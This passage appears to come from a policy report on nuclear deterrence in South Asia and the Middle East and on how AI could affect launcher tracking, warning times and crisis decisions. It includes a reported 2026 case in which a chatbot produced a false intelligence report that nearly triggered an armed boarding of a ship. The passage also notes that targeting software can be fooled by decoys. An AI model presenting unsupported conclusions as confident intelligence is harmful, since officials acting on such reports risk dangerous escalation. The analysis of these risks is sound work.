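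Missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads create similar doubts before anyone fires them. On 27 February 2019, the day Pakistan shot down the Indian jet, Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to say that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood notes that by 2019 the shortest-range version of India's Prithvi missile carried only conventional warheads, while the other versions remained with India's nuclear forces. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, says Indian officials told him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, another American official, that India had deployed its nuclear weapons first. By Pompeo's account, it took hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

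Ajay Bisaria, India's envoy in Islamabad during the crisis, thinks Pompeo overstated the nuclear risk, according to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani leaders saw no real threat of India fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles. The people involved in the crisis disagree about whether anyone sent a nuclear signal, so it is hard to see what shared signals they could have learned from it.

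The conventional strikes of 2019 were no easier to interpret. Yusuf and Zeb say that India's bombs at Balakot hit little more than vegetation, and that India first claimed to have killed more than 350 militants but later said it had meant to show resolve. Pakistan's air force then dropped its weapons about 500 yards from Indian military targets to show that it could have hit them, but Indian media reported that the attack had failed. A deliberate miss looks much like an accidental one, so it works as a signal only if the other side believes the explanation.

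Such disagreements outlast the crisis because leaders also address their own voters. After May 2025, McClafferty found, Indians tended to believe that their country had shown there was room for conventional strikes below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistanis tended to believe that deterrence had held. One of her interviewees called this mismatch among "the most alarming elements" of the crisis. Repetition can create a norm only if both sides draw roughly the same lesson from what happened, and here each government has claimed victory.

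India and Pakistan don't agree on when a crisis begins. India treats an attack by a Pakistan-based militant group as an act of the Pakistani state. Pakistan denies responsibility, and in 2025 it described the Pahalgam attack as a "false flag", staged to justify Indian strikes. Each government could therefore regard its own use of force as a reply. Sood considers this the first way South Asia departs from American and Soviet deterrence theory, which did not account for terrorist attacks by proxies on the other side's territory.

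Reliance on the United States makes signals vaguer still. Yusuf and Zeb rank Washington as the first audience for Pakistan's messages in 2001–02, India as the second and the Pakistani public as the third. A threat meant to alarm Washington into restraining Delhi need not contain any exact message for Delhi. Go-betweens can also introduce errors. During the Mumbai crisis, the American senator John McCain visited the region and indicated to Pakistani leaders that India would attack and that the United States could not prevent it. It was unclear whether his government had approved the message. Pakistan replied through an American admiral, threatening immediate retaliation. A leader who tries to communicate directly may be refused. In 2019 Imran Khan tried to telephone Narendra Modi, but the Indian side told him to pass any urgent message through Bisaria.

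### The missile that India fired by mistake

India's accidental BrahMos launch of 9 March 2022 shows how these arrangements work when something unexpected happens. According to Pakistan's military, its air-defence operators detected a fast-moving object inside India at 6:43 p.m. The object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and crashed near Mian Channu at 6:50. Pakistani commanders had seven minutes at most to work out what it was and decide what to do.

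Pakistan's military spokesman held a press conference the following evening. He said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and that he was not attributing any intention to India, but that India would have to explain the launch. Pakistani officials complained that India had stayed silent for more than 24 hours, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. On 11 March India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

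Accounts differ on whether anyone used a private channel in the meantime. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, reports that officials in Islamabad received no message through the military hotline or any other route. Unnamed Indian sources told a journalist that India had informed Pakistan before the press conference, but would not say when or at what level. CASS replies that no official Indian statement mentions such a message. This is a fair point, since India would have had good reason to publicize a prompt warning if it had given one.

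No agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers tests of ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its launch was not a test. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and the BrahMos carried no warhead. India could still have used the existing hotline without a treaty requiring it.

Pakistan condemned the launch but did not appear to threaten retaliation publicly, Gluck (2022) noted the next day in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*. The circumstances probably explain much of this calm. India fired only one missile, which killed nobody and hit no military target, and the countries were not in a crisis. The missile also crashed before Pakistan could easily have responded, so officers could examine the wreckage before they had to decide anything. McClafferty argues that in a crisis like that of May 2025,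 Pakistan could have mistaken a similar launch for a deliberate attack and retaliated at once. India's government later told a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

India's explanation then changed. An air force inquiry found that personnel had departed from standard procedures, and three officers were dismissed in August 2022, Kadidal reported in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. In a 2024 court filing, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached while a convoy was moving and that the operations team had ignored warnings, according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. Pakistan called India's response inadequate and demanded a joint investigation,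 and the Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi concludes that the launch was most likely deliberate. Her view is hard to reconcile with the officers' dismissal, but an explanation that comes late and then changes will encourage such suspicions. An agreed procedure for such accidents, with a deadline for the first call and a joint review of the evidence, would make these suspicions less likely.

### Do informal norms fill the gap?

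Pakistan's calm in 2022 also fits a more optimistic account, in which the two governments know each other well enough to manage without formal rules. The experts in BASIC's talks spoke of "intimate enmity", a hostility between people who share a history, a culture and a border. Each side is close enough to watch the other's forces and follow its politics, which gives it a sense of the other's limits. BASIC concludes that each government trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war, and that this trust now extends to limited conventional fighting. American and Soviet leaders never had such confidence, and thought that almost any direct use of force between them could quickly lead to nuclear war.

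Yusuf and Zeb reach a similar conclusion from the record of the crises. They describe most of what outsiders call nuclear signalling in South Asia as "noise", meant to put the opponent and third parties on notice without announcing any plan to use the weapons. Both countries keep their arsenals several preparatory steps away from use, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises the paper examines. Provocative nuclear talk has declined with each crisis. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, answered Musharraf's warning of December 2002 by saying that India could "take a bomb or two" and that after its reply "there will be no Pakistan". The troops were already standing down by then, and Yusuf and Zeb dismiss both men's remarks. If both governments can tell noise from a real threat, they share an important unwritten norm.

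Their best example of restraint comes from the night of the Balakot strike. Indian aircraft of a type that Pakistan believed could carry nuclear weapons had entered its airspace. Pakistani leaders did not know what the aircraft had hit or whether more were coming, but they decided to wait for daylight before responding. That restraint depended on having several hours to spare, which is why the loss of decision time is so prominent in arguments about AI.

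This evidence calls for caution because much of it comes from former officials and experts who are judging their own governments' conduct, and BASIC's participants had an interest in rejecting the Western image of South Asia as a nuclear flashpoint. American pressure could also explain some of the restraint that they attribute to familiarity. A 2019 Stimson Center workshop with more than two dozen analysts reached a much less comforting conclusion, that both sides "routinely miscalculate the other's resolve". It also found that in a crisis India wants to hit back harder than it was hit while Pakistan wants to even the score, so they can't both succeed. BASIC warns that the old familiarity is fading as the generation with personal ties across the border dies. When McClafferty looked in the May 2025 crisis for the sources of restraint that BASIC had identified, she found all of them except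 intimate enmity.

In February 2026, Wheeler and colleagues ran two crisis simulations in Bahrain to observe what happens when no mediator is available. Indian and Pakistani participants played two fictional countries, Yellow and Purple, that resembled India and Pakistan. Each game opened with Yellow attacking Purple in response to an alleged terrorist attack. Players repeatedly hoped that the stand-ins for the United States and China would intervene on their side, but the organisers refused. Players consistently took steps that they saw as limited and defensive but their opponents saw as escalation. The second game ended in a ceasefire after the players came to fear the crisis more than they feared each other. Two games without a comparison group can't establish how often crises would unfold this way, and the organisers chose the opening attack. But the participants misread one another even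 though they knew the region well.

India and Pakistan seem to share a few prohibitions. They have left each other's declared nuclear sites alone, and in 2025 India avoided mobilising its army in a way that threatened a ground invasion. They agree much less on what a limited strike is meant to signal, and the accepted limit on such strikes moved in 2016, 2019 and 2025. Because the limit shifts each time someone tests it, it gives leaders little help in guessing how the opponent will react to the next step.

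### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran lack even the disputed arrangements of South Asia. Iran broke off relations after its 1979 revolution and does not recognise Israel as a state. The two countries have no embassies in each other's capitals, no military hotline and no agreement on missile tests or nuclear sites.

Israel's policy on its nuclear arsenal is another obstacle. Since the mid-1960s Israel has promised, at first privately and then publicly, that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In *Israel's NC3 Profile*, the historian Avner Cohen calls this policy "nuclear opacity" and notes that neither Israel's friends nor its enemies have pressed it to acknowledge its weapons. A government that does not admit to having nuclear weapons can't publish a doctrine for using them or exchange lists of their locations. Israel can hint, but Iran has to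 guess what the hints refer to.

JURIST's *Israel's Strategic Doctrine* (2023), published on a legal news site, says that Iran might think Israel's nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they are, because Israel says nothing about how it protects them. *After the Iran War* (2026), from Israel's BESA Center, suggests that Israel should consider ending the ambiguity to make its deterrent more credible. Both are opinion pieces, and neither shows that Iran has ever made this mistake. Ambiguity also has a benefit, because an undeclared arsenal puts less pressure on Israel's neighbours to build their own. As in Pakistan's case, the vagueness is deliberate, and Israel has maintained it for some sixty years.

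Israel and Iran have to send messages through other governments. Switzerland represents American interests in Tehran, and Oman has often carried messages between Iran and the United States, so an Israeli warning may pass through two or three governments before it reaches Iran. India and Pakistan have both been able to appeal to Washington, even when they doubted its neutrality. Iran can't treat Washington as a neutral go-between because American aircraft have bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

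Iran's own signals were ambiguous for a different reason. For years it was a threshold state, one that could build a bomb fairly quickly but had not done so. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) starts from the fact that this ability failed to serve Iran's aims in war, and asks whether Iranian leaders saw it as an asset or as something that invited attack. To get any leverage from its enrichment programme, Iran had to make others believe that it might build a weapon, but the more they believed it, the stronger Israel's case for attacking first. Reassurance would have reduced both the danger and the leverage. An increase in enrichment could be a bargaining move or the first step towards a bomb, and international inspectors provided some of the few facts that both sides could use to tell the difference. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, so Israel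 has to judge Iran's intentions largely from Israeli intelligence.

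## Could AI help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces?

A missile on a truck survives a first strike only if the enemy doesn't know where it is. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks missiles will soon be unable to hide this way. He argues that AI, combined with drones, hacked phones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles, that militaries could not reliably follow until recently. Lieber and Press (2017) had already argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers were undermining the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment, because more accurate weapons can destroy hardened shelters and better remote sensing can find concealed launchers. Horowitz is more doubtful, mainly because finding a launcher is only part of destroying it.

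### From an image to an explosion

The attacker first needs data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. The limits on collecting it come mostly from hardware. As Clary and Narang (2019) explain in *India's Counterforce Temptations*, ordinary cameras in orbit are mostly useless at night or through thick cloud. When few satellites carried good cameras, one or two weeks could pass between usable pictures of the same place. Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud, but a country has to build or buy them. AI can suggest where to point existing sensors and let drones patrol with fewer operators.

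AI helps much more with combining the data. Bracken compares the task to the phone apps that American car insurers give drivers a discount for using. The insurer learns a customer's driving pattern from their location, speed and turns, and can work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military could combine radar images, radio traffic and data from missile crews' phones in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drivers install the app willingly and take it everywhere, while a missile crew can leave its phones at the base.

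Software can also search far more pictures for launchers than human analysts could, but when launchers are rare, most of its alarms can be false. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 trucks, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other trucks. It has then flagged 95 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so fewer than one in ten alarms is real.

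To disarm a rival, the attacker then has to track all of its mobile launchers at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes these launchers as extremely hard to locate for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy once the attacker has accurate, current positions. Software can predict where a truck will reappear after it enters a tunnel, but it can't track the truck on a road that no sensor covers. Horowitz thinks anyone who assumes simultaneous, real-time tracking is putting a lot of faith in uncertain technology.

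Finally, the attacker must pass the position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves. Software can speed up the choice of weapon, but not the missile's flight. Pakistani operators watched the stray BrahMos for about seven minutes in 2022. In that time, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover nearly 5 kilometres. A missile aimed at the truck's old position would miss unless it received updates in flight or carried a nuclear warhead with a wide enough blast. An armed drone already overhead would avoid most of this delay if it survived the enemy's air defences.

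A launcher survives if any step fails, so the weakest step limits what better software can achieve. If weapons arrive in time in only 70 percent of cases, perfect recognition and tracking can't raise the chance of destroying a given launcher above 70 percent.

### Why small forces are exposed first

An attacker that wants to rule out retaliation has to destroy every launcher. Let *p* be the probability of finding and destroying any one launcher, and assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The probability of destroying all *n* launchers is then *p*ⁿ. The values of *p* below are invented.

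| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% |

When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the risk of losing everything grows by 49 percentage points for the small force and by 13 for the large one. By this measure, small forces are more sensitive to better tracking. But in relative terms the large force's risk grows more, by a factor of about a thousand, compared with less than six for the small force. If *p* then rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the large force's risk grows more in percentage points as well. Moderately good tracking therefore endangers small forces, and near-perfect tracking would also endanger large ones.

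According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI, another reason large arsenals are safer for now is that even an attacker with excellent AI needs a great many weapons to destroy hardened and dispersed targets.

Missile defence can intercept some of the missiles launched by forces that survive the attack. Suppose that *p* is 0.80, that each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and that the attacker's interceptors stop half of them. The chance of stopping each launcher from delivering its weapon rises to 0.90. Against 10 launchers, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation is then 35 percent, up from 11 percent without missile defence. Against 40 launchers, it is 1.5 percent.

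The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of this calculation. A storm, a jammed data link or a software flaw would affect the search for every launcher at once. If an attacker's system works well on four days out of five, when *p* is 0.95, and badly on the fifth, when *p* is 0.20, the average is still 0.80. But the chance of destroying all 10 launchers rises from 11 percent to 48 percent, and the chance of destroying all 40 rises from 0.01 percent to 10 percent. On a bad day, about eight launchers in ten survive. Shared errors make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely, and remove much of the safety that a large force gets from numbers. An attacker that could tell good days from bad would be especially dangerous.

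Decoys help the defender. If a country mixes 10 real launchers with 10 fakes that the attacker can't tell apart, and the attacker has 15 weapons that each destroy one target, the chance of destroying all 10 real launchers is under 2 percent.

### Pakistan's launchers and India's surveillance

Kristensen and Korda made the following estimates for January 2026.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
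| Nuclear-capable aircraft | 48 | 36 |
| Land-based missile launchers | 88 | 126 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 16 | None in service |
| Warheads for aircraft and land-based missiles | 152 | 162 |
| Warheads for submarines | 12 | 0 |
| Other stored warheads | 26 | 8 |

Pakistan's force looks less fragile than the ten launchers in the example. With all 126 launchers on the road and a *p* of 0.95 for each, India's chance of destroying every one would be about 0.2 percent. Some of those missiles, such as the Nasr, are too short-ranged to threaten India's main cities. If India targeted only the 48 medium-range launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be about 9 percent, and it would still face the aircraft and the other missiles.

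These figures apply only after the launchers have left their bases. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pakistan keeps its missiles at possibly eight or nine garrisons, four or five of them along the Indian border. Pakistan stores the warheads separately. A former director of its missile complex said in 2013 that each weapon is kept in three or four parts, each in a different location, and that crews would assemble it only "at the eleventh hour". An attacker that struck before the launchers dispersed would have far fewer places to hit, although each garrison would take several weapons to destroy. If the attacker also hit the warhead stores, any surviving launchers might have no warheads to fire.

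Pakistan is therefore most vulnerable to a surprise attack, and AI adds little to that vulnerability. Anyone can already buy satellite images of the garrisons, and Kristensen and colleagues have spotted Shaheen-II missile launchers at two of them. Better tracking would matter more later in a crisis, because it could undo the protection Pakistan gains by dispersing its forces. Even so, the researchers can't say how many nuclear-capable missile bases Pakistan has, or reliably tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones. Indian intelligence presumably knows more, but the researchers' difficulty suggests that plentiful imagery isn't enough to locate the warheads.

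India's sensors improved greatly even before recent advances in AI. Clary and Narang report that in 2003 India's best satellite cameras had a resolution of about 6 metres, enough to detect a hangar but almost useless for finding a truck. By 2018 India had at least six satellites with resolutions between 0.6 and 1 metre, which can distinguish one type of missile from another. It also had two radar satellites. Companies were offering daily images at 3 to 5 metres, and 3-metre images can show whether support vehicles are present at a missile base.

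Drones may matter more than satellites because they can stay overhead. In 2003 India had two types of drone, with ranges of 160 and 300 kilometres. By 2018 it had Israeli-made Herons that could circle above almost any part of Pakistan. Their radar could detect a vehicle leaving a suspected nuclear store and then take a detailed image of it. But the Herons were vulnerable to Pakistani fighters and some Chinese-made air-defence missiles, so India might lose many of them early in a war, just as Pakistan's launchers were dispersing.

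Horowitz's point about distance matters less here than it would for Russia or China. According to Clary and Narang, the headquarters of all three Pakistani services and of the Strategic Plans Division, which runs the nuclear forces, lie within 150 kilometres of the border. India could reach them quickly and doesn't need AI to find them. Horowitz's objection about simultaneous tracking still holds, since 126 truck-mounted launchers are as many to follow in a neighbouring country as in a distant one.

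Clary and Narang conclude that India is quietly preparing for possible counterforce attacks on Pakistan, but they acknowledge that nearly all its surveillance systems have other uses. *Resisting the Counterforce Temptation*, a reply published by South Asian Voices, points out that India's missiles are following a global trend towards solid fuel and greater accuracy, and that the newer ones are also harder for an enemy to destroy. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, although analysts increasingly debate how firm that policy is.

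India also has to protect its own weapons from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) judged that more accurate Chinese missiles could threaten India's deterrent, depending partly on how well India conceals its strategic reserves. One of India's responses is the Agni-V missile, which carries up to three warheads so that a few surviving launchers could still inflict heavy damage. Clary and Narang warn that India could also use such missiles in a first strike on Pakistan, and Pakistani planners can't tell from the missile which use India intends.

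Pakistan has similar worries about Indian missile defence. It says its Ababeel missile, designed to carry several warheads, will help its force survive as regional defences grow. The Ababeel was still not in service in January 2026. South Asian Voices' *The New Era of Counterforce in South Asia*, a discussion of Lieber and Press's ideas, predicts that this kind of competition will favour the richer side, in this case India.

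### Submarines are harder to follow

To follow a missile submarine, an attacker needs seabed sensors or uncrewed vehicles that can trail it quietly for weeks. Horowitz accepts that AI could help, especially where submarines have to pass through narrow waters. The US Navy has worked to train software to outperform people at tracking. But signals travel poorly under water, and small underwater vehicles have little room for batteries. Watching even a few narrow passages would take very many sensors, and better software doesn't solve the problem of powering them.

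India therefore has some protection that Pakistan lacks, though not yet much. Kristensen and Korda thought up to three of its four missile submarines might be operational in January 2026. CISS (2026) considers three enough for India to keep one at sea at all times, but they seem to have made armed patrols only occasionally, if at all, and India's first missile submarine needed major repairs after an accident in 2017. The K-15, the only submarine missile in service, has a range of about 700 kilometres, so a submarine must stay fairly close to Pakistan to threaten it. The K-4, which Kristensen and Korda expect around 2027, should reach 3,500 kilometres and give Indian submarines much more ocean to hide in.

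Pakistan's first sea-based missile may also arrive around 2027. Until then, its deterrent depends on trucks and aircraft.

### What a government does when it fears exposure

A government acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. India could learn from exercises how often its software loses track of a truck. Pakistan would have to guess, and a cautious planner there would assume a high value of *p*.

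Suppose India and Pakistan both believed that India had a 60 percent chance of destroying a Pakistani force of ten launchers. The 40 percent chance that at least one nuclear missile survived would give an Indian leader a strong reason not to attack, but a Pakistani leader would still have a strong reason to try to prevent the loss of the whole force. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) argues that deterrence will survive AI because no attacker can be certain that a first strike will disarm its enemy. She also warns that merely perceiving that a rival leads in AI could push a state towards high alert or pre-emption. Khan expects the same "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure in South Asia.

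A state that fears a strike on its nuclear forces could move its launchers out of their garrisons. This makes them harder to destroy, but it also takes the weapons away from their most secure sites, and the rival may see the convoys as preparation for an attack. Pakistan would also have to assemble its warheads, because launchers without warheads would not deter an attack. Keeping assembled weapons with their launchers in peacetime would save time in a crisis but increase the risk of accident or theft.

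An incident in 1990 shows how better surveillance could change such a move. During an uprising in Kashmir, Pakistani officials feared an Indian attack on their main uranium enrichment plant. The army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, later said Pakistan had taken steps to suggest it might be dispersing nuclear weapons. According to *How Much Is Enough?*, a book chapter on new nuclear states, other senior officials dispute parts of his account. Neither country could then check the other's nuclear capabilities precisely, so a hint might have been enough. India could now look for convoys, so Pakistan might have to move real weapons to send the same message.

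Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them or cut their communications may authorise officers in advance to launch. A strike on the capital then can't prevent retaliation, but an isolated officer with bad information could start a nuclear war. Leaders may also plan to fire on warning, which is especially risky between neighbours whose missiles arrive within minutes. Horowitz thinks that fear of faster, AI-driven warfare could encourage both practices.

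Building more launchers is a slower response, and a safer one during a crisis. In the example above, going from 10 launchers to 40 reduces the risk of losing them all from 60 percent to 13 percent. In an earlier study, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Bracken warned that better tracking would lead to arms races for this reason. He saw the United States, China and Russia sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, so the pressure to build more launchers is not confined to newer rivals.

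### How AI can help the defender

A defender can run pictures of its own launchers through recognition software, find out what gives them away and change it. It can also use software to plan movements for times when no satellite is overhead, and to vary routes so that crews don't fall into habits. Bracken's method depends on patterns of behaviour, and there would then be fewer for it to detect.

Machine-learning systems can also be deceived. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe them as particularly susceptible to attacks that compromise their integrity and cause critical errors. A defender might try to fool them with camouflage or false radio traffic. If a disguise deceives the software once, it will probably work wherever the defender uses it, so the attacker could miss most of the force. Crude decoys are less useful than they used to be, because analysts can tell fake aircraft from real ones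 in images as sharp as India's. A convincing fake launcher may have to move, give off heat and transmit like a real one.

AI could also make some weapons harder for an enemy to find and destroy. Horowitz notes that a country with few nuclear weapons might put some on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that could stay out for months. He doubts that most governments would do this if they thought it would weaken their control.

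The attacker can retrain its software when it discovers a trick, but it may not discover the trick before a war. The defender can't test its camouflage against the enemy's secret software, so both sides could be overconfident. Two Indian specialists have made contradictory claims about satellite imaging. In 2011 an official of India's defence research agency said of the country's own mobile Shourya missile, "It cannot be detected by satellite imaging." Six years later a former Indian imagery analyst, writing about a suspected Pakistani weapons store, wrote that "Nothing can be hidden from satellite imagery."

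## Could AI hurry or mislead leaders in a crisis?

AI could make a crisis more dangerous without helping either side find the other's launchers. A leader who wrongly believes that an attack is coming, or has no time to check, may escalate even if both arsenals are safe. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines how AI affects three causes of inadvertent escalation that Barry Posen identified in 1991.

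One risk is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to defend itself frighten its rival. Drones that India buys to protect its troops might look to Pakistan like a means of hunting its missiles. Another is the fog of war, or confusion about what is happening and why, which AI can worsen by giving leaders too many reports, some of them false. The last is offensive doctrine. An army that plans to open a war by destroying radars and command posts faces the entanglement problem that Posen saw in NATO's plans.

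Johnson's account is theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested how the new disinformation techniques would work in a nuclear crisis. Many of his examples concern the United States and China, so his explanation of how AI might raise the danger is stronger than his explanation of why the danger would rise most in South Asia.

### Minutes for a missile, days for a crisis

Flight times limit how long a leader has to react to a launch. *Night of Murder* (Lewis) and *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) estimate them for ballistic missiles, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives figures for cruise missiles.

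By a simple physics estimate, a ballistic missile would take roughly nine to ten and a half minutes to fly between Iran and Israel's cities. A projectile on the most efficient arc takes about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to cover a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Israel's cities are about 1,100 kilometres from western Iran and 1,600 from Tehran, so the arc takes between eight and nine and a half minutes. The engine burn adds roughly another minute.

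| Weapon and route | Flight time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indian BrahMos cruise missile to Pakistani territory | 2–5 minutes | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* |
| Pakistani ballistic missile to New Delhi, shortest case | 5 minutes | Mian and colleagues |
| Indian Pralay ballistic missile to Islamabad | Under 6 minutes | Lewis |
| Pakistani Shaheen ballistic missile to New Delhi | 7 minutes | Lewis |
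| Iranian ballistic missile to Israel | 9–11 minutes | Calculation above |
| Pakistani subsonic cruise missile to Indian territory | 10–15 minutes | *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* |
| Submarine missile to the United States, low trajectory | 10 minutes | Lewis |
| Soviet intercontinental missile to the United States | 30 minutes | Lewis |

Other estimates for India and Pakistan range from under three minutes (CISS) to about ten (Institute for Policy Studies). The time depends largely on whether the target is a border town or a capital.

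The superpowers used their half hour for a series of checks. According to Himal Magazine, a Nepali publication, satellites and radars detected a possible launch within a minute and a half, and staff then took about two and a half minutes to interpret the data. If the threat looked real, senior commanders conferred while bomber crews started their engines. No one asked the president for a decision until after that.

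A five-minute missile flight leaves too little time to assess a warning and consult a leader. Scientific American reports that a radar India imported from Israel could fix a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which leaves 190 seconds. If Indian staff took as long as their American counterparts to interpret the data, they would have 40 seconds to reach the prime minister, brief him and get an answer. American scientists once needed eight minutes to establish that a warning was false. Mian and colleagues conclude that warning in South Asia would at best allow time to confirm that the signals were genuine. Any response would have to be automatic and settled in advance.

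That analysis dates from 2003, so AI can hardly be the cause of the short warning time. India and Pakistan are so close together that their leaders already had almost no time to decide. Israel has a few more minutes, and because Iran has no nuclear warheads, an Israeli leader can wait for the missile to land without risking the loss of the country's nuclear arsenal.

AI could shorten the hours and days in which leaders decide whether to strike at all. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* distinguishes this period from the final minutes of a crisis and argues that it has shrunk dramatically. If software lets an air force choose its next targets in an hour instead of a day, a second wave of strikes can follow before the other side has worked out the purpose of the first. Its leaders may respond on incomplete information or let local commanders respond for them.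 Sahar Khan warns in her commentary for APLN that, in a rapid exchange, those commanders might have only seconds to verify a threat.

Governments do not always attack as soon as they can, which weakens the argument that AI would hurry leaders in a crisis. In 2019 India waited twelve days after the Pulwama bombing to strike Balakot, and Pakistan's leaders then waited for daylight to respond. Both governments chose their timing for political and diplomatic reasons, and faster planning software would not have forced either to move sooner.

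### How often is an alarm right?

Real attacks are rare, which causes warning systems the same trouble that rare launchers cause a search of truck traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious radar track in 1,000 is a real attack. A classifier catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are attacks and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that any given alarm is right is

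99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 percent.

An officer who knows only that the system is "99 percent accurate" could easily believe the reverse, that 99 alarms in 100 are real.

A second sensor helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. According to Scientific American, geese and turbulence can fool radar, while odd reflections of sunlight can fool infrared satellites, so the two should seldom fail together. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 to 91 percent. If it detects nothing, the chance drops to about 0.1 percent. But if the sensors share a weakness, so that half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, two alarms mean only a 16 percent chance of attack.

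A hotline is a different kind of check because an attacker can lie over it. A denial helps little unless it comes with an explanation that the other side can verify, such as a stray missile's course and where it will land. We assume here that a rival who has not attacked gives such an explanation in time in 80 percent of cases, and that an attacker successfully fakes one in 10 percent.

| What happens after the first alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
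|---|---|
| No hotline, no second sensor | 9% |
| The rival gives a checkable explanation | 1% |
| The hotline works, but no explanation comes | 31% |
| Attackers explain themselves as convincingly as innocent rivals | 9% |

A good call nearly removes the suspicion, while silence on a working line more than triples it. The last row describes a line that neither side trusts, which is no better than having none. McClafferty heard roughly that complaint about the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies. Missing or distrusted channels therefore make any imperfect classifier more dangerous, even if an older pair of rivals uses the same software.

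A hotline helps most with slower events, such as a wandering drone, an unexplained convoy or a suspected cyberattack, because nobody can place a useful call in 40 seconds. The error rates in the example could also change in wartime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. If jamming and drone swarms raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 percent, only 2 percent of alarms would be correct. A crisis also makes a real attack more likely, which raises the share of correct alarms, but no one can say in advance by how much.

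### Why people believe the machine

An alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real is dangerous mainly when someone treats it as a near certainty, and automation bias makes that more likely. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI, divide decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict events and those that recommend an action. They think even a purely descriptive system can push a commander towards escalation through its layout and choice of words. An operator who understands how the system works may still lack the time to check its output.

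The standard counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. Petrov correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Nazir and Imtiaz, in their article for the Irregular Warfare Center, attribute his decision to his knowledge of how the satellites could fail. They ask how an official today would challenge a 94 percent launch probability from a deep-learning model that can't show its reasoning. Their question is fair, but one officer's good judgement is weak evidence of what most officers would do. The false alarm also came 34 years into the Soviet–American nuclear rivalry, from a system without modern AI.

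A more recent case did involve AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, described how American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

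Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to answer the boarding with force and both governments would have had to keep escalating, which the evidence does not establish they would have done. But software did make an error, a familiar format made it look like ordinary intelligence, and the U.S. military began to act on it. People had time to check the source material and caught the error. The mistake happened even though the United States is an experienced nuclear power and the Pentagon already had written principles for the responsible use of AI.

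### A drone that nobody ordered across the border

In a crisis, leaders have to judge whether the other side's military moves are deliberate, and autonomous drones make that harder. When a piloted aircraft crosses a border, the other side can assume that the pilot either meant to cross or got lost. A drone that picks its own route or target may also have crossed because its software did something no officer intended. All three cases look the same on radar, so leaders could mistake a software fault for a deliberate strike and retaliate.

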